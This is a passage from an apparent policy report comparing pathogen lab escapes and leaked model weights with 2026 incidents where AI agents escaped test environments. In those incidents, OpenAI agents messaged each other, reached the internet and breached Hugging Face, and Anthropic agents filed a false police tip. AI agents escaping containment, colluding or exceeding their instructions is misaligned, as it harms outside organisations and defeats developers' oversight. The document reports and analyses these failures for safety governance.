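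The research organisation RAND compared groups with and without a model in a study of 45 people and found that those with a model did not produce significantly better plans. OpenAI reached a similar result with GPT-4 and 100 people, half of them with doctorates in biology. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not publish enough detail for outsiders to judge it. Gryphon Scientific took part in all three studies, so much of the early evidence on both pathogen experiments and AI models came from one firm.

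Peppin and colleagues, several of whom worked for AI developers, concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Models have since improved so much that this conclusion is now mainly of historical interest, but the researchers' criticism of the method still applies. A plan is only one stage of an attack, which also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and they knew of no study linking better information to success at the later stages.

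Hong and colleagues addressed part of that gap in the 153-person laboratory trial that Chan and colleagues cite, published in February 2026. In the preregistered trial, which ran from June to August 2025, novices attempted five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference of about one person.

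This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because so few people succeeded in either group that a trial of this size had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true doubling of the completion rate. A reliable test would have needed roughly 640 people. The group with models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, but the trial is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

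*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the computer-based study, provides contrary evidence. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants worked on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models outperformed experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so better-trained users might have gained more.

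The simplest explanation for the difference is that a model can give a novice the answer to a computer problem but can't do the laboratory work. The novice still has to handle the equipment, notice when something has gone wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice.

The two studies also measured success differently. One scored individual answers, while the other measured completion of a sequence, which requires success at every step. Someone with a 50% chance at each of five independent steps has about a 3% chance of completing all five. If a model raised the chance at each step to 60%, the chance of completing all five would rise to about 8%. That would more than double the expected number of people who finish, but a trial of 153 people would probably be too small to detect the increase.

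Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of models released in 2026. Several generations of models have appeared since Hong and colleagues' trial ended, so its result can't support a claim that current models are safe. The computer study can't show that current models are dangerous either, because no one has measured how much of that advantage carries over to the laboratory. Larger trials that record progress at each step, as well as completion, would give reviewers more evidence.

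Until those exist, developers can estimate relative risk, as Gryphon did when it compared altered viruses with natural ones, but they need to choose the baseline carefully. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor could approve ten successive models that each increase a novice's chance of success by 20%. The tenth would make success about six times as likely as it was before the first. Comparing every model with the same baseline, such as a novice who has only the internet, would reveal the accumulated increase.

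## Records of laboratory escapes and of leaked model weights

Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier argued over four laboratory infections because few better figures existed. No worldwide rule requires laboratories to report accidents, so anyone who wants a global count has to search journals and news reports. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* and found 309 people who had caught infections in laboratories, eight of whom died. They also found 16 accidental escapes, in which a pathogen got past a containment barrier, though in four of these it went no further than the laboratory. Chatham House (2023), a London policy institute that took part in the research, called the review the most comprehensive of its kind to date.

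### What the counts include and miss

Half of the 309 infections were with *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, and 109 came from one outbreak in American teaching and clinical laboratories. The United States accounts for 238 of the infections, probably more because of how it reports them than because its laboratories are careless. The total excludes the 10,528 people infected after a leak from a factory in the Chinese city of Lanzhou, 34 times as many as in the main count, because Blacksell and colleagues list that incident among the escapes.

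The list of escapes has faults. It dates a release of *Brucella* bacteria in the United States to 2018, but the only reference for that entry is a newspaper article from 2015, so at least the date must be wrong. The list also omits an incident that *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* describes. In 2005, laboratories in 18 countries received H2N2 influenza by accident in kits meant to test their skills. H2N2 had not circulated in people since 1968. CDC and the World Health Organization (WHO) told the laboratories to destroy the samples.

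Canadian law has required licensed laboratories to report exposures since December 2015, so Canada's records can help show how much such searches miss. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections in those six years, whereas Blacksell and colleagues found three Canadian infections in almost 22 years. A later review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), extended the period to 2024 and counted 712 infections worldwide. Three more years probably can't explain most of that increase, so the total must depend heavily on how researchers search.

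American rules on select agents produce a fuller record for a small group of laboratories. CDC received 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved infections, and none of the infected people died or infected anyone else. About 10,600 people had approved access to these agents in 2010. If the number was similar throughout the period, there was one infection for every 6,800 person-years of approved access. The rate among NIAID's full-time BSL-3 workers was nearly 70 times as high, perhaps partly because many people with approved access seldom enter the laboratory.

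### Five cases

#### The 1977 influenza

H1N1 influenza stopped circulating in people in 1957. In May 1977 it reappeared in north-eastern China, then spread through the Soviet Union and around the world. Most of those who fell ill were under about 20 and had no immunity to it. Estimates of the death toll vary widely. Influenza viruses mutate constantly as they spread, but the 1977 strain was almost identical to samples from around 1950. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* presents this as evidence that somebody had kept the strain in storage, and describes a laboratory accident or an escape from a live-vaccine trial as the most likely origin.

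Better containment might have prevented the pandemic if a laboratory worker caught the virus by accident, but it would have made no difference if scientists gave volunteers a vaccine made from virus they had not weakened enough.

Some evidence links the 1977 outbreak to vaccine research. Many samples from 1977 grew poorly at higher temperatures, a trait that vaccine developers select for when they weaken a virus. A 1976 outbreak of a different H1N1 strain at Fort Dix, an American army base, had also revived interest in vaccines. That April, experts at a WHO meeting urged extreme caution over live vaccines made from the Fort Dix strain, because they had heard that several investigators planned to test some. But some of the 1977 samples lacked the temperature trait, and Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that there had been an accident. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological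 indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, treat the case as a confirmed laboratory release, which is too definite because nobody has identified the laboratory.

#### SARS, 2003–2004

After the SARS epidemic ended in 2003, the virus infected workers at laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. In Singapore, a graduate student with too little training was studying West Nile virus in a sample contaminated with SARS virus. In Taiwan, a scientist hurrying to catch a flight cleaned up a leaking waste bag without proper protection and then flew to a conference. Neither the student nor the scientist infected anyone else.

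In Beijing, a student apparently failed to inactivate a sample of the SARS virus and contaminated a microscope room. Four people at the institute became infected separately. One of them, who did not work with the virus, infected her mother and a nurse. The mother died, the nurse infected five more people, and the authorities quarantined 747. Official reports that April left out two of the institute's infections, which dated from February.

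#### Pirbright, 2007

Foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, sheep and pigs, appeared on a farm in southern England in August 2007. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated anywhere. The nearby Pirbright campus came under suspicion because a government-funded institute and a vaccine company there both used the strain.

Investigators traced the escape to a damaged pipe that carried waste from the vaccine plant to the institute's treatment works. People at the site had known about the damage and left it unrepaired. Floodwater and the tyres of construction vehicles brought contaminated mud to the farms. Farmers lost 1,578 animals to culling, and the outbreak cost an estimated £200 million. The institute and the company blamed each other.

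#### US federal laboratories, 2014

In June 2014, CDC staff moved anthrax bacteria they believed were dead into laboratories with less protection. They discovered the mistake about a week later, when bacteria grew on plates left in an incubator. Another CDC team had contaminated a mild bird flu sample with H5N1 and sent it to a poultry laboratory, whose chickens died. The CDC team learned why in May, but the agency's leaders did not hear of it until July. That month, workers moving a laboratory on NIH's campus found the forgotten smallpox vials. Nobody fell ill in any of these incidents, but they helped bring about the funding pause that October.

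#### Lanzhou, 2019

A factory in Lanzhou that made *Brucella* vaccines for animals used expired disinfectant in July and August 2019. Its exhaust gas carried live bacteria downwind to a veterinary institute and nearby neighbourhoods. Brucellosis causes fever and joint pain that can last for months. Doctors found the first cases in November, and a year later 10,528 of the 68,571 people tested had been infected. The authorities reported no deaths. Dhawan and colleagues call this the largest laboratory outbreak on record, which can be true only if the 1977 influenza is excluded.

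### Why containment fails

Much of the trouble in these five cases came from ordinary work such as cleaning, shipping and drainage, and none of the cases is known to have involved an experiment intended to make a pathogen more dangerous. They are therefore better evidence about how laboratories and vaccine factories handle pathogens in general than about such experiments.

Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of the infections to procedural errors and about 7% each to needle injuries and spills. Procedural errors include carelessness, poor training and the wrong protective equipment, so the category can hide the institution's part in an accident. The Taiwanese scientist cut corners, but WHO investigators also found that his laboratory ran shifts of 12 to 14 hours and had no procedure for reporting incidents. Training alone may not prevent infections, since most of the infected Canadians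 were highly educated and had years of experience.

Laboratories have repeatedly failed to inactivate pathogens over many decades. In 1955, Cutter Laboratories in California sold polio vaccine that still contained live virus, which left 164 people severely paralysed and killed ten. In 2015, less than a year after the CDC's mistake with anthrax, the US Department of Defense found that it had been shipping live anthrax too.

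Poor maintenance caused an anthrax leak at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Workers removed a clogged exhaust filter and did not replace it, and the machines kept running. The leak killed 66 people by the official count. The government blamed contaminated meat, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident 13 years later.

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds every earlier list incomplete, partly because the case studies rely on self-reporting. Investigators also recognise some escapes more easily than others. The 1977 influenza virus and the Pirbright foot-and-mouth virus stood out because they matched strains that had disappeared from nature decades earlier. If a worker catches a strain already circulating in the city, doctors will probably assume that the infection came from outside the laboratory.

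Even an outbreak caused by an old strain does not prove that the strain escaped from a laboratory. In 1995, an outbreak of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia. The virus matched one used in a local laboratory, and many investigators concluded that it had escaped. Then a nearly unchanged virus caused further outbreaks between 2000 and 2003, far from any laboratory that worked with it, and some of the same researchers reconsidered.

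### Two leaked models

The record of leaked model weights is much shorter than that of laboratory escapes. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan to download the weights through a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but a file-sharing network has no central store to delete from. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

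In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model that performed unusually well for one that anyone could download. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was his company's. He said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. Mistral had built it by further training Meta's openly released Llama 2. Mensch did not demand that the user take the model down, and suggested crediting Mistral instead.

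*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites both incidents and counts at least one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time. In both incidents, the developer had given copies to outsiders and somebody passed one on, apparently without a break-in. In this respect the leaks resemble the H2N2 kits more than a theft from a freezer, because strong security at the developer's own premises would not have helped.

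No theft or leak of a leading developer's closed weights appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. Related events suggest that this lack of public cases is weak evidence of good security. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, who learned of it from the *New York Times* in July 2024. *AI #192*, by thezvi, reports that testers reached Anthropic's internal messages in October 2026 through flaws in other companies' software.

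Anthropic considered theft a serious enough risk to stop the initial training of a new top-tier model for more than a month so it could strengthen protection of its weights and other secrets, according to Таралеж's *Anthropic повече от месец е спряла обучението на нов модел*, which cites Reuters. The pause was an expensive precaution, but it does not show that anyone had tried to steal the weights. The public learned of it only because the company disclosed it in its papers for a stock market listing.

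Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, which AI developers call distillation. In October 2026 OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which began on 1 July and grew sharply late that month. The operators did this without breaking into a database. In one method, they copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model in another to decrypt it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*. OpenAI attributed a core group of accounts to people associated with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, but could not tell whether one group had run the whole campaign. A record limited to stolen files would omit this kind of loss, much as a freezer inventory would omit a virus rebuilt from its published sequence.

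### RAND's security levels

RAND's report interviewed experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five security levels for model weights. Each corresponds to a more capable attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers working alone or in small groups, who look for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
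| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states give top priority |

The protections become much more burdensome at the higher levels. At SL4 a company must have four independent layers of security, vet its investors and employ staff who can find unknown software flaws. At SL5 it must have eight layers and store the weights on a completely isolated network, except when customers are using the model. Even people with approved access must be unable to carry large amounts of data out of the room.

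RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024 and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. The experts agreed fairly well about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit authorised access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

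Unlike biosafety levels, these levels measure protection against attackers who study the defences. A filter that traps anthrax spores this year will still trap them next year if somebody maintains it. But Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. A company could therefore slip from SL3 to SL2 while keeping the same protections.

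Outsiders can't say with confidence which security level any leading developer has reached. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that companies do not state their levels publicly, and that some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers, so meeting it would not by itself amount to SL3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could significantly help someone make biological weapons, but this doesn't show that the company had reached that level.

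Work on SL5, the highest level, has continued. Nevo, lead author of RAND's report, proposes a national programme to reach it, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a first version of detailed requirements for data centres. But a company that protected its weights perfectly could still lose the knowledge needed to produce similar ones. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal a training method, and proposes five separate security levels for such knowledge.

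### An escaped pathogen and a leaked file

The two kinds of incident differ in ways that affect which precautions are worth the most:

| | Escaped pathogen | Leaked weights |
|---|---|---|
| Does it spread by itself? | Yes, if it is contagious | No, people copy it |
| Can anyone recall it? | Sometimes, if they act early | Not after publication |
| Does it lose force with time? | Often, as people become immune | The file doesn't, but newer models overtake it |
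| Who notices? | Doctors, vets and other laboratories | Everyone if it is posted, perhaps nobody if a thief keeps it |
| What does one escape cost? | Usually little, occasionally a pandemic | No large harm traced so far |

Public health workers can end an outbreak while the chain of infection is short. Quarantine stopped SARS in Beijing, and culling stopped foot-and-mouth disease in England. The 1977 influenza spread too far to contain, and its descendants circulated for about three decades. A developer has no equivalent of quarantine once strangers have downloaded a model. If a thief hasn't shared the stolen copy, the police might seize it, but they could never be sure that no others existed.

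A stored pathogen can become more dangerous over time. Nobody born since 1968 has been exposed to H2N2 in circulation, so the share of people without immunity grows every year, and so does the risk from a forgotten vial. Model weights can lose value relative to newer models. LLaMA was impressive in early 2023, but a criminal today would have no reason to prefer it to the many better models anyone can download. The file still has all its original abilities, though, and its holder can add to them with further training and better tools.

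A laboratory escape that makes people or animals ill is hard to hide completely, although the warning may come months late, as it did in Lanzhou. Dhawan and colleagues think that reporting works better for animal diseases than for human ones. Governments must notify the World Organisation for Animal Health within 24 hours of confirming an outbreak, and they can lose their export trade if they delay. Stolen model weights make nobody ill, so the developer may be the only party able to detect the theft, and it has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

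Reporting rules for stolen model weights are limited. California's SB 53 counts the theft of a frontier model's weights as a reportable incident if it results in death or injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is stricter, since it asks signatories to report such a theft within five days, but the reports go to the European Commission, so the public may still not find out. RAND notes that the size of a frontier model makes unauthorised copying easier to detect.

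A thief gains a great deal from one successful theft of model weights. RAND cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. How much harm the thief could then do is unknown. Two leaks led to no traceable disaster, but so small a sample is compatible, at 95% confidence, with disaster following up to 78% of leaks. Both leaked models were also far less capable than those of 2026, so they provide little evidence of how much harm a leak would do now.

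### Leaks and open releases

Many developers publish their model weights on purpose, a practice with no close counterpart in pathogen research. Biologists share dangerous strains with other laboratories that can contain them, but they don't offer samples to anyone who asks. Publishing a virus's genetic sequence is more similar, but the reader must still build the virus, whereas someone who downloads a model needs only suitable computers to run it.

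Once the weights are public, a leak and a release have similar effects, because in either case the developer cannot monitor use or enforce its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless".

Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents, because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its analysis as an attack. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open weights. Many of them profit from widespread use of AI, but the Hugging Face case supports their claim that defenders need capable models they can control.

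A low number of leaks therefore doesn't mean few people can run a powerful model without supervision. Securing a closed model also achieves less once someone openly releases one with the same dangerous abilities.

The main advantage of a planned release is that the developer has time beforehand to test for dangerous abilities, remove hazardous training data, and host the model for several months to see how people misuse it. If the results are bad, the developer can keep the weights private, which is no longer possible after a leak.

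## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

In the best-documented incidents of 2026, AI agents doing training or test tasks got onto the internet and into other organisations' computers, although the model weights stayed with the developers.

### How OpenAI found out about the Hugging Face intrusion

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. For many tasks, it had not given the AI agents internet access or a way to communicate with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message an agent left for others to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed both behaviours in late May.

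On 4 July, heavy activity by the AI agents caused a shared internal system at OpenAI to fail. Security staff closed some of the weaknesses and rebuilt the system, which erased the messages. The company then restarted its cybersecurity tests. The managers overseeing the repair did not know about the messages or their importance. By 8 July AI agents were back on the internet, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. By then, AI agents had also taken control of one of the company's own research clusters.

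Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI realised who had carried out the attack only after it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

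The AI agents were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks in attacking software. Of these, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that looked impossible, and some looked for answers on other companies' systems. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The break-in did not improve the scores. Many of the agents already had the answer they needed but continued because they had read that the scoring required more, which was not true of OpenAI's version of the test.

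OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, to investigate. They found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page report therefore covers how the agents worked together, but not why staff did not act on what they saw in May or why the company took until 19 July to notice the attack. On those questions, the public has only OpenAI's own account, which is fairly frank. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) based its criticism of the company on that account. Still, an organisation that has had an accident should not choose what period investigators examine.

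### Other incidents and how long they took to report

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta and Google also had cases, which involved an outside tester. In June, OpenAI's agents entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September.

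Anthropic disclosed more cases on 9 October. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, on 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not specifically prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic's AI agents also sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department, which did not process them because they were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

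Anthropic said that these cases had "minimal real-world impact", and nothing reported so far contradicts that. The delays are more worrying:

| Incident | When it happened | Who was told, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face and the public, by 21 July | About 10 days |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June | Australian government, September | About 3 months |
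| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | The public, 30 July | Up to 4 months |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | Philadelphia police, early October | More than 11 weeks |

The Philadelphia police called the delay in their case "unacceptable". Anthropic discovered its incidents in late September, according to a White House statement quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, so the tip went unnoticed for about ten weeks and then unreported for perhaps two more. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the delay after discovery.

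Outsiders sometimes notice these incidents first, as Hugging Face did. The Russian news site The Insider (2026) reported that the research organisation Transluce had recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Education Department's website by AI agents that Transluce believed were connected to OpenAI.

### Comparison with laboratory accidents

Many of the causes resemble those of laboratory accidents. Most laboratory infections follow from mistakes in ordinary work, and several of the AI incidents began with a wrongly configured test. The term "misconfiguration" can obscure as much as "procedural error" does, because it draws attention to one setting and away from the people who should have checked it. When a developer uses an outside tester, each may assume that the other has closed off the environment. Shared responsibility caused similar problems at Pirbright.

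Leaders in both kinds of institution were also slow to learn of problems. OpenAI's leaders took about as long to understand what a team had seen in May as CDC's leaders took to hear about the H5N1 contamination in 2014.

AI developers have a large advantage over laboratories in tracing how an incident happened. A laboratory worker who falls ill may never learn which splash or needle was responsible, but OpenAI could go back through its records and date individual messages to the day. It could have used those records much earlier. During many of its training runs, the company had software monitor the models' written reasoning, but it did not do this during the tests that led to the intrusion. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That is plausible, though the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

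#### Would a 24-hour rule have helped?

The 24-hour duty to stop and report in the July 2026 pathogen policy applies to experiments that turn out to be more dangerous than planned. Laboratory accidents fall under other rules, such as the duty to report releases of select agents. An AI equivalent of the 24-hour duty would therefore require a developer to report when a model begins to do something dangerous, even if it has not yet harmed anyone.

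Under such a rule, the OpenAI team that saw unauthorised internet access in late May would have had to halt the training run and notify an outside body about six weeks before the break-in, which might well have prevented it. However, the team would first have had to recognise what it was seeing, and OpenAI says the significance of the messages was not understood at the time. The rule would work better with a trigger that needs no interpretation, such as any internet connection from an environment that is supposed to have none.

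On 9 October Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents. This should help victims, but individual notifications do not give other developers a record to learn from. In its October report, Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly because some had asked it not to. A shared register could respect that reasonable request by recording what failed and how long it went unnoticed without identifying the victim. Pathogen laboratories have no single register either, which may be one reason they keep repeating mistakes, as they did with live anthrax in 2014 and 2015.

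### Training without the live internet

After July, OpenAI built stronger barriers around its research systems, extended monitoring to tests of its more capable models, and set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It also began rewarding models for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping, instead of trying increasingly risky alternatives. This last change may matter as much as the barriers, since the impossible tasks caused so much of the trouble. It has no equivalent in biosafety, because pathogens can't be trained to stay contained.

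Some of the company's existing protections would have helped if it had used them. It ran the tests without the safeguards in its customers' versions because it wanted to learn what the models could do. When it later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A hundredfold reduction in the roughly 700 AI agents that joined the attack would still have left about seven, and they could have passed on what they found. Such safeguards can also make a model look less capable than it is, which defeats the purpose of the test. Monitoring doesn't have that drawback, so the company had less excuse for leaving it off.

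OpenAI's largest change was to remove the live internet from training. It gave its models an "offline world" of saved web pages, where they can still learn to browse and use applications. It announced the change on 23 October, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces. The offline world was already in use on 20 September, when a model found a way out of it through a misconfigured network setting. OpenAI halted frontier training until 1 October to strengthen the barriers.

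During the halt, OpenAI set teams of its most capable AI agents to attack its own research environment. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the agents worked through hundreds of billions of tokens. They found previously unknown flaws in the software that separates one computing environment from another, and a way for isolated AI agents to exchange messages. OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. That statement does not rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would detect.

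In November OpenAI repeated that frontier training should have no live internet access, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. It added that the July intrusion showed why developers should not rely on isolation alone. The rule covers only the research stage, so the company still has to find out how a model behaves when employees use it on the internet.

Isolation on this scale has drawbacks. An OpenAI security engineer, writing anonymously in September, explained that training uses many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers keep building and changing the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in practice mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the gain in safety would justify this for a company acting alone. The Greek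 news site InfoCom (2026) reports both views. OpenAI avoided the worst of the problem by cutting off the models but not its staff. TechCentral.ie reports that the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside links. Maximum-containment laboratories have the same difficulty because air, waste and people have to leave the building, and engineers put much of their effort into those few exits.

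Anthropic also restricted its models' internet access during testing, about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. It is unclear how long either restriction will last. OpenAI will keep its restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it did not describe those safeguards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

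### Rasmussen's criticism

The title of Angela Rasmussen's October essay, *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, plays on the proverb about people in glass houses. "Bioweapons" probably refers to Anthropic's September report on five attempts to use Claude for dangerous biology. Leong (2026) describes one of these attempts in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, in which a user connected to a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for work to make chikungunya virus more transmissible.

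Rasmussen retells the year's AI incidents as though virology laboratories had caused them, and imagines an ordinary person's response to each. At first this person wants somebody to investigate and check that the laboratory is secure. After a few more leaks, the person asks for stricter government rules, then for outside oversight, and finally wonders whether Congress still exists. Rasmussen says that real virologists work under institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, and "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks".

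Her thought experiment exposes a double standard. If a virus had escaped from a university and infected people in another country, few would accept the university choosing the inquiry's dates or waiting three months to tell the other government. The AI companies did both. Her accusation that they did nothing to improve containment is less fair, because by the time her essay appeared on 20 October, OpenAI had published its plans for stronger barriers and Anthropic had restricted its models' internet access.

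A company's poor containment doesn't make its warnings about biology wrong. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of risky experiments, was pleased that a company had drawn attention to the five cases. In *Anthropic Park 2*, he responded to other scientists who had played the cases down, and he accused academics of disdain for regulation. He pointed out that the users in all five cases had tried to hide their identities, which conscientious researchers have little reason to do.

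Virology's record is weaker than Rasmussen's essay suggests. According to RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025), nobody has to report internationally on BSL-4 laboratories, and only three of the countries with such laboratories have national policies for overseeing dual-use research. In the United States, many of the rules Rasmussen relies on don't apply to private laboratories that take no federal money. The journalist Alison Young has spent more than 15 years uncovering accidents at prestigious American laboratories, and her interviewer at 80,000 Hours concluded that they happen "disturbingly often". Some of these accidents became public only because reporters investigated. Under-reporting in virology doesn't excuse it in AI, but it means AI developers would need a better system than the one laboratories have.

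One could also reply that the comparison with viruses is weak because a pathogen escapes when a person makes a mistake or equipment breaks, not by searching for a way out. OpenAI had tested the environment that its AI agents left in July, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. They also shared what they learned, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. In at least one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so after another agent posted a message telling it to. Some other agents read the same messages and refused to take part.

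This difference strengthens Rasmussen's case for outside oversight, because it makes containment harder for AI developers than for virologists. It also changes what an inspector would need to check. A laboratory can test its filters at fixed intervals because a virus can't learn how they work between tests, but an AI developer has to retest its barriers for each more capable model, using attackers at least as capable as that model.

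## How self-restraint by scientists and AI developers has turned out

Some of the rules that Rasmussen contrasts with the AI industry's conduct began as restraint by scientists. In 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and those colleagues apparently did. In 2017, AI researchers hoping to repeat that success met at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed the experiments in 1975. AI researchers and their employers have since tried principles, open letters, pledges and pauses.

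### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was the first to hold back. In 1971 he planned to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object that the combined DNA might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed that part of the work (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

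By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had moved genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, using a method that other laboratories could easily copy. Scientists who heard about the work at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. He gathered a small group in April 1974 and later recalled one member, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

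In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to defer two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories also asked NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer. Boyer and Cohen, the scientists who were furthest ahead, both signed.

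The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first in the history of science and says everyone observed it. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that no violation came to light.

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in February 1975. Berg had chosen the final list of participants, who disagreed from the start. James Watson, who had signed the letter seven months earlier, now wanted to end the moratorium without adopting the strict categories that one panel proposed. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked which of that panel's members had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience.

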